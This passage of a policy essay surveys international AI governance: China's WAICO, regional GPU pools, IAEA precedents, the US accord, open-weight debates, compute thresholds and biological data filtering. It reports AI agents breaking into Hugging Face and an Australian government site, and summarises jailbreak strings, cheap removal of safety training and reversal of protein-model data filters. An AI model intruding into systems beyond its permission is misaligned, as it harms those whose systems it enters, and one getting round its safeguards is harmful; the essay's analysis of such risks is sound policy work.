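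China has made this case the centre of its AI diplomacy. In September 2026 its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that "certain major Powers" were trying to keep their lead through monopoly, dpa-AFX reported. He said that rival technological blocs held back smaller countries and would produce incompatible standards, which was itself a threat to security. He asked for open-source cooperation, but also said that technology giants should accept regulation by law. In July President Xi Jinping had warned against stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. At a later meeting in Beijing, an Iranian official made the same complaint more bluntly, saying that technological restrictions deepen inequality. He asked for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models, Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish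 specialized department on AI ethics* reported.

The complaint has some basis. In September 2022, weeks before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said his country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The plans of Belfield, Trager and MIRI would all use access to chips as a reward or penalty. Exporters would often be deciding whether their own competitors were safe enough to buy chips. Developing countries have long made the same objection about trade in chemicals.

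One way to tell a safeguard from a denial of access is to check whether the excluded country could do anything to qualify. If it could buy the chips after passing a law and accepting an audit, the rule has a purpose besides holding it back. The complaint is fair when no change in the country's behaviour would be enough. Some governments can't pay for a regulator and may be unable to meet even a fair condition, so a plan like Trager's would have to include help for them.

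China's interests also differ from those of the countries it speaks for. It has far more computing power than any country except the United States, and it wants the most advanced chips. Kenya would gain a great deal from a few thousand ordinary ones. A deal could satisfy either country without giving the other what it wants.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO is nevertheless outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding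 nations*, 2026).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. An earlier list of 37, in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, has 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but not India, the United States, or any country in the G7 or the European Union.

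The agreement gives WAICO no inspectors and no power to license or stop research. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes its main provisions:

- **Scope.** WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and bring national strategies and technical standards closer together.
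- **Decisions.** A Council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. A Secretariat carries out the decisions.
- **Money.** Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies, individuals and other governments may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims.
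- **Membership.** Any state may apply, and a member can leave on a year's notice. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras worries that two countries could form a quorum in an organisation of three. China ratified the agreement first, in early November, and Russia accepted it later that month. The Russian site Klerk.ru lists 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of the Russian government's decree, so the date may apply only to Russia.

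WAICO's promises are still small next to its ambitions. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year across all of them. Its influence may come from standards instead. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, notes that most members have limited technology of their own and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese standards by default. A ministry that builds its health service on one country's models and training, whether Chinese or American, may find it expensive to change supplier later.

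### Regional pools of processors

At the Barbados summit in November 2026, Guterres asked for a risk framework within a year. The summit also produced a proposal on access. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports that the organisers did not set out to negotiate formal rules. Gill, whom Goldberg interviewed the week before the summit, said risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, as well as in a few American and Chinese laboratories.

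The summit issued the non-binding Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and charities jointly set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

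A shared pool of chips makes sense because a small country may need a thousand for one month and none the next. But as Gill and Dhar say of India's offer of 38,000 subsidised GPUs, chips in Hyderabad are of little use to a researcher in Accra until someone has settled who may use them, in what order, and what happens to the data.

A pool could also be large enough to concern a regulator. At the speed that MIRI's staff assume, 1,000 H100 chips would take less than two weeks to pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and about three years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP at which Belfield would require a licence. Belfield's regulators could therefore leave the pool alone, but MIRI's treaty would put it under constant inspection.

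### What can be shared safely

The risk depends on what the recipient gets and whether the supplier can take it back:

| What a body could share | What it could add to the danger | Can the supplier stop it later? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing time on a shared cluster | Users could train a harmful model or strip the protections from an open-weight one, but the operator can vet users and watch for large jobs | Yes |
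| A model offered as an online service | Users may get harmful help if the provider's filters fail | Yes |
| An open-weight model | Anyone can remove its protections, so the danger grows with its abilities | No |
| A narrow application, such as a program that reads X-rays | Usually very little; tools that design molecules or proteins are an exception | Only if it runs on the supplier's computers |
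| Training for people | Very little for doctors or regulators, more for engineers who learn to build large models | No |

Countries that fear being denied access have good reason to prefer open-weight models, since no foreign government can switch them off. For the same reason, very capable open-weight models are the riskiest item in the table. A model well behind the frontier adds little danger, because people who want to misuse it can already find something similar. Shared clusters are a reasonable compromise for research, because a scientist can train her own model on one and the operator can still refuse a job. But she has to trust the operator not to refuse her for political reasons, which is an argument for letting the region's own governments run the cluster.

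### The IAEA's record as a supplier

The IAEA has shared nuclear technology for more than sixty years, in keeping with the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, expert visits and training abroad. The main fund's target in recent years has been roughly €90 million to €100 million a year, or well under €1 million for each of about 150 countries and territories. Governments contribute this money voluntarily, while inspections receive more than €150 million a year, mostly from compulsory dues. Developing countries have complained for decades that funding for technical cooperation is less secure than funding for inspections.

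Much of the IAEA's help is in fields other than nuclear power. The agency trains cancer specialists, helps hospitals obtain radiotherapy machines and teaches hydrologists to trace groundwater by its isotopes. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar rid its main island of the tsetse fly, which carries a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilized with radiation. Wild females that mated with them produced no young.

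Critics say that the IAEA programme has also helped countries move towards building nuclear weapons. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba had received more than $55 million in assistance between 1997 and 2007. The US Department of Energy had reviewed 1,565 proposed projects and thought that 43 carried some risk of proliferation. The IAEA approved 34 of those. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

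That correlation doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle assistance. The American review found a possible risk in fewer than 3 per cent of the projects. But a few projects may be enough for a weapons programme, and the IAEA approved most of the ones that worried the reviewers.

The IAEA later showed that it could be more selective. In November 2006 its board declined to help Iran with a reactor at Arak that was well suited to making plutonium, but approved other Iranian projects. A month later the Security Council said the agency could help Iran only with food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The IAEA fully or partly suspended 22 of its 55 projects there and continued the rest.

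An AI body could sort narrow applications in the same way, since a program that finds tumours in scans, like a radiotherapy machine, is of little use to a weapons maker. General-purpose models are much harder to sort. A model that can advise a vet on cattle disease may also be able to advise someone who wants to spread one, and the supplier cannot provide one ability without the other. This is a strong reason to offer poorer countries cheap, dependable online access to the most capable models before offering them the weights.

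## The case against a global regulator

Inspections, certificates and a shared laboratory would all need a new international institution, which the United States government does not want. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejects global governance of AI altogether and wants each country to make its own laws. Some scholars also oppose a new institution, though many of them do not object to international rules. Nabil objects only to a single agency for all of AI and would give the work to existing UN bodies. Defenders of open-weight models mostly object to limits on who may have a model, and one of them, Gomes, even argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) for a body like the IAEA to supervise the chips.

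### Laws made by elected legislatures

Amodei and Altman asked for international standards at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026. Kratsios warned at the same meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. He said that elected representatives would make the laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

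A serious democratic objection to a global regulator is that voters couldn't remove the people who run it. They can vote out the politicians who passed a national AI law, but the council members of an international agency answer to governments, some of which never hold free elections. Treaties are also hard to change. If a rule turned out to block valuable research, a national parliament could repeal it in weeks, while a treaty body that works by consensus would have to persuade every government that benefited from the rule.

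Kratsios also doubts that the UN knows enough. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. He has a point about expertise, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or for a few national testing institutes. But his government voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which is meant to help other countries understand the technology.

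He is also concerned about innovation. In New Delhi in February he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. At the Council he promised "permissionless innovation", which means that people may build and try things without asking first, and the government deals with any harm afterwards. When countries make their own laws, a bad law does most of its damage in one country, and others can see the result and avoid the mistake. They lose that comparison if every country adopts the same rule. The evidence on how much rules have slowed research in practice differs from field to field.

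He said the government had worked with leading developers on testing new models and had set up clearing houses where organisations coordinate repairs to software weaknesses. He concluded that the risks of AI were "not a reason to pause" development, Anews reported. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would watch AI "through the Department of Justice", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

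Both men said "superintelligence" where most people would say AI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Their rejection of global control therefore applies to programs that analyze X-rays as well as to the hypothetical systems that MIRI wants to ban.

### The White House accord

Six days after the Council meeting, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Each company promises four layers of checks:

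1. It monitors its models during training and after release for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

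The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. According to the accord, in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

This rule restricts research about as little as a safety rule can. It bans no topic and requires no permit. It still applies earlier than many product laws, because the promised checks start during training. On paper, they cover unreleased models such as the one behind the July intrusion.

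Trump called the US AI accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcing companies' promises, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also has no common auditor or agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Developers that did not sign, whether in China or the United States, have made no commitments under it.

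The US government has other tools. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027.

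Clayton has been stricter in tone than Kratsios. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August, he cited the case as a reason to consider compulsory incident reports. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's charter reportedly also raises the possibility of a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Some Democrats want more, and Representative Lori Trahan complained that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported.

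Her complaint exposes a weakness in Kratsios's case. He told the Council that elected representatives would legislate, but the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation and praised the companies for policing themselves. It has a reason to be wary of new rules, because companies may use safety as an excuse to lobby for regulation that keeps out competitors, as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned. But if Congress passes no law, the companies make most of the decisions, and American voters can't remove them either.

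### Harm to people who had no vote

While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. The site held health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Economists call this kind of harm a spillover because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

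Kratsios's democratic argument also counts against leaving regulation to national governments, because AI research in one country can affect people in others. Australia's parliament can regulate models that people sell or use in Australia, but it can't send an inspector to a laboratory in California. For Australians, American law on AI research is already made by foreign officials they can't vote out. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio told the Council that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI.

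Two governments can sometimes deal with a spillover between themselves, so the existence of spillovers does not settle whether the world needs a regulator. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, and it set rules for how the smelter operated. The ruling limited what a private company did inside Canada without the need for a global smelting regulator.

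But Canada had agreed to the tribunal, everyone could see where the smoke came from, and money could make up for the damage. Money could not make up for an engineered epidemic, and an AI agent's victims may not know who attacked them. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion five days before OpenAI said the models were its own, and Albanese did not speak publicly about the June breach until September.

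A duty to warn the other government quickly and pay for repairs might be enough for breaches like the Australian one. But if research in one country could kill people in many others, compensation afterwards is no use, and other countries have a much stronger claim to some say before the work begins. The strength of that claim depends on how likely such a disaster is, and governments disagree about the likelihood.

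The benefits of research cross borders too. If a cautious majority of states held back a line of research that would have led to a cancer drug, patients in the countries that voted against the limit would also wait longer. They would be as powerless as the Australians were in June. The spillover argument supports giving outsiders a voice, but it gives no reason to use that voice to restrict research rather than protect it.

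### One body or many

A government could accept Bengio's points about borders and still oppose a single AI agency. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest case for this view. A regime complex is a group of partly overlapping institutions that govern one field, with none in charge of the others. In the regime complex for climate change, the UN climate convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer set obligations, a scientific panel assesses the evidence, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects, and a network of big cities makes its own plans.

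Governing AI requires at least four kinds of work, according to the paper: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. Each needs different members. A scientific assessment gains authority if every country takes part, but an agreement on how to test frontier models could start with the few countries that build them. If one agency did all four jobs, a dispute about military AI could delay a training programme for doctors. Separate bodies can also begin with voluntary commitments and strengthen them later, while a treaty covering everything might take many years to negotiate.

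Nabil reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He gives three examples of what people want a UN agency to fix: weapons that choose their own targets, governments that use facial recognition against their citizens, and poor countries that lack AI. These are problems of arms control, human rights and economic development, and the UN already has people who work on each. He would set up working groups to find out where AI affects their work, then start projects inside existing bodies. He expects voluntary principles to work better than binding rules because China, Russia and the United States disagree on so much, and he notes that even talks on autonomous weapons, a fairly well-defined subject, have struggled. He also thinks AI's risks are harder to define than nuclear ones. Still, he allows that some complex issues might eventually need a new UN institution.

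The Carnegie paper acknowledges that with nobody in charge, institutions duplicate one another's work and leave gaps between them, and governments become harder to hold to account. A state that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival, which political scientists call forum shopping. A government that wants to avoid limits on its laboratories could join the most lenient body and truthfully claim to be cooperating. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because quarrels between the great powers have left its governance badly fragmented. It recommends that governments agree on shared principles at the outset and invite their rivals to some meetings, as Britain did when it included China in its 2023 AI summit.

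Institutions for governing AI are multiplying faster than shared principles. In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation identified three kinds of effort under way at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's own new bodies. China's WAICO adds another, so countries can already choose between several forums.

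The more serious gap concerns research. Existing agencies mostly divide responsibility by how a technology is used. The World Health Organization could write guidance on AI in hospitals, and the International Civil Aviation Organization could write it for aircraft. A general-purpose model in training has no use yet, so no agency would cover it until its release, when all of them would and each would test it differently. None of them would have been responsible for the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face.

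A small body that dealt only with the largest and most dangerous research projects could fill this gap and leave the rest to others. The Carnegie paper accepts that some functions may need entirely new institutions, so such a body would fit within a regime complex. It would avoid Nabil's main objection, which is to an agency "without a specific mandate", but his doubt that governments can agree on the risks would still apply. Amodei's narrow agreements rest on the same idea, that states can bind themselves on one danger without creating a regulator for all of AI.

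### Open models and outside scrutiny

Defenders of open-weight models worry about any rule, national or global, that limits who may have one. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with such processors, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most countries can't train a large model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If a regulator stopped developers from publishing models, these countries would have to rent access from a few foreign companies, which could raise the price or cut them off.

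Publication also lets outsiders find faults. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to generate strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots ignore their safety training. Their method needed access to the models' inner workings, but the strings also worked on closed systems, including ChatGPT. Without open models, the companies behind those systems might have learned of the weakness later, perhaps from criminals.

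Tight restrictions on a model can also hinder defenders. According to The Business Times, Clément Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

Gomes adds that restrictions may only move the danger out of sight. In the 1990s the United States tried to control exports of strong encryption and failed, because people could copy the code. Physical chips can be smuggled too. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price that MIRI's staff assume, that is about 5,000 chips. Running together, they would take roughly seven months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. One smuggling ring could therefore supply a large illegal project, though a slow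 one. Gomes's other evidence is weaker. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. This shows that office workers break workplace rules, but not that people who want to build weapons could evade a restriction as successfully.

The encryption story also supports the other side, since it shows why a regulator would have to stop a dangerous model before its developer publishes it. Gomes replies that closed models are no safer against tampering. Researchers removed the safety training from a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the service that lets customers adapt it. But a company that runs such a service can inspect what customers submit, close accounts and repair the fault, none of which is possible once the model is on a stranger's computer. Gomes grants that limits on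 access can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities, and claims only that this gain may disappear if people have no supervised alternative.

The argument from outside scrutiny is stronger. A company can give evaluators full access to a closed model, but it chooses them and may not choose those most likely to embarrass it. A regulator that restricted open-weight models would have to give independent researchers another way to examine the models, or accept that some faults would stay hidden for longer.

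Gomes still sees a role for governments, and ends the paper by proposing an international body, similar in function to the IAEA, to oversee AI hardware. New AI chips would contain tamper-resistant parts that could confirm facts about a training run without revealing the model. Three rules would come first. The chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold set well below the frontier. They would report to an authority at regular intervals, and lose some functions if they missed a deadline. Finally, the most capable models could run only on approved machines, so that nobody could copy them without permission. Several governments would have to agree before anyone could slow or disable a chip, because Gomes fears that a single government might use the power against its critics or competitors.

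The last of these rules would plainly restrict how people deploy models, though Gomes says none of them would restrict training or deployment. If a model runs only on approved machines, a researcher in Nairobi can't download it and run it on her own computers. For frontier models, the plan would therefore end much of the openness that the paper sets out to defend. Smaller models, which are the ones most universities and hospitals can afford to run, could stay open.

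## Can hazardous AI research be separated from useful research?

Belfield would restrict only the largest training runs, and Gomes only the most capable models. MIRI's staff would add a list of forbidden subjects. All of them assume that a regulator can find the dangerous research without stopping much of the rest. Governments, companies and scientists already use four dividing lines, which can first apply at different points in a project:

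| Dividing line | Earliest point at which it can apply | Where it was in use in 2025 or 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | EU AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP); California's SB 53 (10²⁶ FLOP) |
| Measured capability | During training, once there is something to test | EU AI Act, alongside compute; OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| Subject and data | Before the work starts, or when a scientist asks for the data | Viral data left out of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open |
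| Publication or release | When the work is finished | US export controls on two Anthropic models |

### Training compute

A compute threshold is the easiest line to apply, because the regulator only has to compare a planned training run's compute with a fixed number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some organisations from burdensome rules to protect innovation. Universities benefit most. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* reports that several American universities had between 100 and 300 H100 chips for research. At the chip speed MIRI's staff assume, 300 H100s would take about ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

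It is much less clear how much computation governments should allow in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which give figures. Those four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, one starting at 10²² FLOP and two at 10²⁵ FLOP.

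A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. That figure dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months. The EU also treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At least 201 models had reached that lower threshold by mid-2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

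Developers can produce a more capable model without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new material), reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model, and giving a finished model more computing power to work on each question. The last needs no extra training, and no existing threshold counts it. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Gomes points out that EU guidelines put duties only on people who modify a model significantly, although someone can remove a model's safety training with very little computing power.

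### How better methods erode a threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments set a fixed threshold there, above which training requires a licence. Better training methods and data then reduce the computing power needed for the same ability. After two years, a developer could train a model with that ability without a licence, using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁶ ÷ 3²) if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁶ ÷ 6²) if it falls sixfold a year.

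The last column below shows how long a university with 300 H100 chips would need, again at the speed MIRI's staff assume:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Needed after two years | Time on 300 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 years |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2½ years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 weeks |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 weeks |
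| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 1½ days |

Nobody knows which row is right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The published estimates he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on any test that could compare them over several years, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrived at a median of about tenfold this way, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

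Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the high figure in the title came from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used far more computing power than necessary. Later models will inevitably look efficient by comparison. But a regulator may care about this comparison because it shows how soon others can cheaply match the first model with a dangerous ability.

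Some evidence suggests that small laboratories would catch up more slowly than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which it says help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, much of the apparent improvement came from building bigger models, and a limit on their size would slow it. Ho thinks this is plausible but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the paper extrapolated from there to 10²³. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown: researchers need computing power to test new methods.

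Better data may reduce the computing power needed to train a capable model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A small laboratory that can use another developer's frontier model may therefore need much less computing power than that developer did.

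Governments can lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to do this quickly, and the EU's law, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. Each reduction also brings more harmless projects under the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A threshold can give a regulator some years of warning but is a poor permanent boundary between safe and dangerous research.

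### Measured capability

Regulators care about computing power mainly because it roughly indicates what a model will be able to do, so testing the model would be more direct. The EU does this in principle. Its law defines a systemic-risk model by its "high impact capabilities", and passing the 10²⁵ compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A company can try to rebut that presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it is equally capable.

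Companies also act on test results before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. The company tightened its controls during training and paused some of the work. In September it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (that a model does what its developers intend) throughout training.

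Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test can distinguish between two models of the same size. But at least part of a model must be built before it can be tested, and testers find only the capabilities they look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main threshold for this reason. A model that passes may also become more dangerous when users later fine-tune it or connect it to other software.

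OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more general measure, perplexity, in November 2026. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score means better predictions. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in method. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although the company released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages. Perplexity may help companies compare their pace, but a regulator could not tell from it whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

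Computing power and test results work best together as measures. A regulator can use computing power to decide which projects to test, and the test results to decide what to restrict. This approach misses small, specialised models, which need a rule based on their subject matter.

### Subject

A rule that regulates research by subject can apply before a model is trained, and to models of any size. MIRI's treaty would regulate research on new training methods this way. But reviewers would have to judge the research from a description alone. Boulanin and colleagues found that smaller companies rarely treated dual-use risks as a priority and felt much less able than larger companies to deal with them, so a regulator could not rely on every applicant to spot the danger.

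Even a very accurate review would flag mostly harmless work. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists propose 10,000 projects, of which 10 are hazardous. Reviewers flag 9 of those 10 and miss one, but they also flag 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless projects, which is about 100. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 109 flagged projects are hazardous.

If the regulator banned everything on the list, it would stop about 11 useful projects for every hazardous one. It would do much better to use the list to choose projects for a second review. If a second panel were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first panel's, it would clear all but one of the 100 harmless projects and flag about 8 of the 9 hazardous ones. The two panels together would miss two hazardous projects instead of one, and 100 harmless projects would be delayed, but hardly any useful work would be lost.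 In practice, two panels reading the same vague proposal would probably make some of the same mistakes.

### Biological models and their data

Hazardous research is especially hard to separate from useful research in biology, because medical researchers often need the same knowledge as an attacker. A 2022 experiment by Urbina's team showed a similar problem in chemistry. The team worked for a small American company whose software suggested new drugs and avoided molecules that were likely to be poisonous. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they changed the software to favour toxic molecules. Within hours it had suggested thousands of molecules, including known nerve agents, though turning a predicted molecule into a working weapon would still take much more work.

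The model was far too small to reach any of the compute thresholds that governments use. A reviewer who judged the work by its subject would have seen drug discovery, and the company had collected its toxicity data to make medicines safer. Only the aim had changed, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose fits the case better than any rule about the software.

Developers of biological models have since tried to prevent dangerous abilities by leaving out training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference in 2025.

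One proposal sets out five levels of control for newly created biological data. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones. For the most sensitive levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, known as a trusted research environment, and take away only results that somebody has checked. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, its weights would have to stay there. English researchers already use a similar system, OpenSAFELY, to study health records, though not for large AI training runs. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

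The plan assumes that a model needs data about dangerous viruses to become good at predicting them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) noted that nobody had fully assessed whether leaving out that data would still work if an adversary fine-tuned the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, have now tested this on one family of protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

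Researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They tested how well each model could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and identify which distant parts of a protein touch each other. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as those trained with them at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Filtering out viral proteins therefore worked, and it did almost no harm to research on anything except viruses.

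Within virology, the filter affected the wrong research most. Predictions worsened most clearly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed for the influenza family, so an HIV researcher would notice the difference but somebody interested in pandemic flu might not. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the filter did most damage where the unfiltered models had been best, so the pattern may differ in other models.

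The safeguard was also cheap to undo. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and recovered almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and less than $80 of computing time. By the usual rule of thumb, training that model took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so both steps would fall below the reporting threshold in MIRI's treaty. According to Maiwald and colleagues, another team's filter for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters resisted tampering far longer than other safeguards, but would still cost less than $100 to reverse.

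The team trained only one model of each kind and measured skill at predicting proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. The $80 does not include the work of finding the right data. A control is more promising at that step, because the models did not become good at a family of viruses without data from it. But most of the relevant data for protein models is already public, and Bloomfield's levels would protect only data that scientists produce from now on.

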